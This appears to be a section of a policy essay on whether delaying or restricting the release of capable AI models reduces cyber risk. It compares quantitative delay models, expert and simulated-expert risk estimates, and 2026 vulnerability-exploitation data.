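A supporter of release can start with the case where the adversary already has an adequate substitute. A restriction then takes nothing from the adversary but still keeps the system from defenders. In this case, safeguarded release beats controlled access in the baseline if it reduces the yearly harm from the capability gap by more than 0.08. Under the model's equations, the average reduction is about 0.38. Controlled access could still come out ahead if opportunistic misuse were much higher than in the baseline.

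The think tank CEPA applies this reasoning to policy, arguing that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He also thinks skilled attackers gain less from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation. That argument is mostly about the attackers whom restrictions are least able to stop, rather than newcomers.

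Lambert is less worried about newcomers too. He wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk. He later doubted the word "fine" because he expected an expensive period of repairs. His judgement is relevant to how many new attackers there would be and how much harm they would do, but it rests on a few weeks of public evidence.

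Controlled systems can also fail if a provider suffers a breach, cuts off users suddenly or comes under political pressure. The baseline sets the one-time loss from such failures at zero, but it ranges as high as 0.65 across the 2,048 combinations. A loss of about 0.16 would be enough to put immediate safeguarded release ahead of permanent access for selected defenders.

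## How far can the numbers be trusted?

Commey's 2,048 runs varied the inputs but kept the same equations. Running the same delay through several models shows how much the result depends on the equations.

### One delay, four structures

Suppose a restriction would delay a dangerous capability by six months, and an analyst wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe within four years. The central values below mostly come from earlier examples, and the ranges are illustrative.

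| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year risk without the delay | 16.8% | 3% to 30% |
| Time constant of defenders' learning, τ | 12 months | 6 to 36 months |
| Exposure that defenders can never remove, v∞ | 0.3 | fixed |
| Time for the number of holders to double | 6 months | 4 to 12 months |
| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | 3 months | 1 to 12 months |

Under first-arrival risk, if defenders do nothing with the six-month delay, the probability q stays at 16.8% no matter when the first dangerous actor gets the capability. If defenders use the six months, q is multiplied by the remaining exposure, 0.3 + 0.7·e^(−0.5), or 0.72. Under per-actor growth, the delay removes half of the actor-years, as before. In the fourth case, defenders learn, but the first dangerous actor may find a substitute before the six months end. Defenders get 2.6 months on average in this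 case, and the average exposure is 0.87.

The last two columns show how changing one input at a time affects the saving. "Speed" means τ in the second row, the doubling time in the third, and the wait for a substitute in the fourth.

| Structure | Risk with delay | Points saved | Share of risk removed | Points saved, speed varied | Points saved, overall risk varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival, idle defenders | 16.8% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
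| First arrival, learning defenders | 12.2% | 4.6 | 28% | 1.8–7.4 | 0.8–8.3 |
| Per-actor growth | 8.8% | 8.0 | 48% | 4.9–10.5 | 1.5–13.7 |
| Learning defenders, quick substitutes | 14.6% | 2.2 | 13% | 0.9–3.7 | 0.4–3.9 |

Changing the model's structure changes the saving by 8.0 percentage points, and changing a speed within one structure changes it by at most 5.6. Changing the overall level of risk has a larger effect, up to 12.2 points, so an analyst who wants to know how many percentage points a delay saves needs a good estimate of the total risk.

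The level of risk has much less effect on the share of it that a delay removes. Under per-actor growth, a six-month delay removes 50% of a 3% risk and 46% of a 30% risk. Changing the model's structure moves that share from zero to 48%. An analyst who misjudges the risk by a factor of ten can therefore still get the share roughly right, but only if the model's structure is right.

### From test scores to probabilities

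Benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests, are the most reliable inputs. For example, AISI's short cyber tasks and CAISI's tests gave about the same lag for GLM-5.2. But a test score doesn't show how many criminals will use a model or how much damage they will do.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses panels of experts to fill this gap, as the nuclear power industry does for accidents it has little data on. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

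Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the approach on one step of an attack. They asked experts for the probability that a criminal group targeting a large company would succeed in creating and deploying malware, and told them to assume it was 25% without AI. For each of five hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench, the experts imagined an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. The fastest human team had solved the easiest exercise in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours.

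The experts' average estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. These estimates come from very few people. Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the task.

The experts worked in two groups and reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is messier than an exercise, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For an exercise that took the fastest team about four hours, members of the first group settled on 55% to 60%, while one member of the second started at 35%. More exercises like these wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about whether exercises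 predict real attacks. The researchers recommend experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

Participants also asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had. Experts who agreed about AI could still give different estimates if they assumed different answers to those questions.

Murray and colleagues used a longer process for their later set of nine cyberattack models. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to estimate the inputs for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them after a discussion. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable.

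The experts' stated uncertainty did not reliably indicate which of them were outliers. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the estimate's distance from the group average was only 0.38 on average, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

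### Panels of simulated experts

Estimating all nine models this way would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where Claude's estimates could be compared with those of human experts, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. Its quantity estimates were much lower than theirs, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplies the total risk was more than ten times Claude's.

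The difference can be this large because the model multiplies its factors. If a panel puts both the number of attackers and the damage per attack 70% too low, its expected loss will be about one-eleventh of the correct figure. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, perhaps because one language model simulated all five.

Some results may come from the method. In two of the nine models, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for attacks without AI. This lowered the average even when their best guess had hardly changed. A simulated panel is useful for finding which inputs human experts should review, but it is a weak basis for estimating the absolute level of risk.

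The nine models leave out how defenders respond, which is a more basic limitation for anyone studying delay. They could help estimate the harm per attacker, but they provide no value for τ or v∞, which largely determine what a delay achieves when defenders are learning.

Scenario judgements are even less reliable. Gan's results depend on a 75% risk estimate that one group made for an imagined future, and nobody can check it against similar cases.

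### Are the probabilities too weak to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid by combining records of smaller impacts with physics. For extinction from AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have only their own judgement.

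Those judgements differ widely, even after long discussion. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

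They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, especially if some bear more of the burden than others. Restrictions on open AI models are one of their examples. They prefer policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. This favours resilience measures such as repairing hospital software faster, which would be worthwhile even if no AI catastrophe were possible, because ordinary criminals attack hospitals too.

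Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare or unprecedented. Numerical forecasts make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately, and Hickman regards them as an addition to scenario planning, not a replacement. This is a good defence of forecasting in general, but a forecaster's accuracy about AI progress is weak evidence that they will be accurate about extinction.

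A stronger reply is that anyone deciding whether to delay a release has to take a position, even if only implicitly, on how much the delay would lower the risk. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that users lose $2 billion in benefits each month. A six-month delay then has to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points to break even. A government that allows immediate release is acting as if the delay would lower the risk by less than that, even if nobody has made an estimate.

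Writing it down shows what the decision depends on. In the four structures, the delay breaks even at these levels of four-year risk:

- about 2.4% under per-actor growth
- about 4.4% with first-arrival risk and learning defenders
- about 9.3% if attackers also find substitutes quickly
- never, if defenders are idle and the first arrival settles the risk

People who disagree about whether the risk is 15% or 30% can therefore agree on the delay if they accept any of the first three structures, but those who disagree about whether it is 1% or 10% often can't. The calculation doesn't show which figure is right, and a choice that implies a particular figure isn't evidence for it.

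Some comparisons hold at any level of risk. A defensive measure that halved the hazard would do at least about as well as the six-month delay in all four structures. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience. But someone still has to estimate whether a measure would halve the hazard, and hospitals may need the six months to put the measure in place.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against models of a single unprecedented catastrophe, such as Gan's, Bostrom's and Jones's. It is much weaker against estimates of recurring crime, because past attacks can be counted. Their argument also doesn't support their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented under the essay, the same uncertainty means the risk could be high, and policies should work reasonably well in that case too.

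An official should not present 16.8% as a forecast, or use a figure like it to justify a permanent restriction. A short delay that a government can end needs less certainty. So does a decision to wait before publishing a model's weights, because publishing is the only one of the two choices that can't be undone.

### What attacks in 2026 can and cannot show

The structures predict different patterns of attack. If danger begins with the first capable actor, harm should jump when that actor gets the capability and change little as others get it. If danger grows with each additional capable actor, attacks should increase after every open-weight release. If defenders learn, attacks should succeed less often against organisations that had more time to prepare. Lambert treats warnings about open-weight models as a prediction that events can prove wrong.

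The best public data are counts of software flaws. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 vulnerability pulse* (2026) and *Don't swing at everything* cover the first half of the year. The October figures come from Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports a separate count, taken from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

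| Period | Published flaws | Flaws that attackers exploited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | – | about the same as in 2025 | Cisco Talos |
| To mid-2026 | almost 200 a day by late June | up 13% | Cisco Talos |
| January to August 2026 | from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 | Greig |
| To October 2026 | up 105% in a year | up 37% in a year | Hinton |

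Exploitation rose during 2026, but the sources disagree about how much. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, a pace about 67% above that of 2025, while *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives an increase of almost 100% from the same research. The Talos figures may differ from Google's because they count something different, the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to have used.

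GLM-5.3 cannot explain most of the increase in Google's data, because Z.ai published the weights only in the last days of the period. Earlier open-weight models, closed models or the growing number of published flaws might have contributed. The Talos figures suggest that exploitation grew faster after June, when GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared. But defenders were also publishing far more flaws in those months, so the timing doesn't show what caused the faster growth.

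Published flaws rose much faster than exploited ones, so the share that attackers used fell by about a third. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 flaws in Microsoft's September update and 1,415 in October's, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similarly low share in July. These figures suggest that attackers are unlikely to exploit the typical flaw that AI finds, but as in Mosk's comparison, a falling share doesn't mean fewer attacks.

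Counts of exploited flaws are also a crude measure of harm, because a flaw that criminals use against one company counts as much as one they use against thousands. The counts are small, too. At the pace Google reported for 2026, attackers start using about 53 new flaws every three months. A 20% increase after a release would add about 11 in that time, roughly as many as chance alone could produce. A modest effect could therefore go undetected for a year or more, though a doubling would stand out.

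The speed of exploitation may be more informative than the totals. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that software makers have already disclosed and fixed, and think AI may be helping attackers study the fixes. Ament and colleagues showed this is possible by using GLM-5.3 to attack six recent versions of Firefox. The security firm Rapid7 found that most exploitation now begins within days of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports an average of three days for serious flaws. Organisations typically take weeks to repair such flaws, so many remain exposed long after attacks begin.

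It is harder to find out which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share could be higher, because victims see the intrusion but not the tools behind it. Lawfare describes a rare exception, in which researchers obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Both are closed models, so keeping open-weight models off the market would not have prevented these attacks.

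A proper test would need records that nobody yet collects together. To measure access, investigators could record which AI models they find on seized or compromised machines, and when each kind of attacker first used them. Software makers could publish each week the share of users who have installed a fix, which would measure τ more directly than counting patches. Monthly attack counts would need to separate methods that a new model makes easier from those it hardly affects, such as using stolen passwords. If only attacks of the first kind increased after a release, the model would be a more likely cause than a general rise in crime.

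Some of this work may soon have funding. ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with Saxe, mentions a planned organisation with an eight-figure budget to track trends in AI and cyber risk. Within a few years, its data could show whether ordinary attacks increase with the number of capable actors, but they would be much less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.
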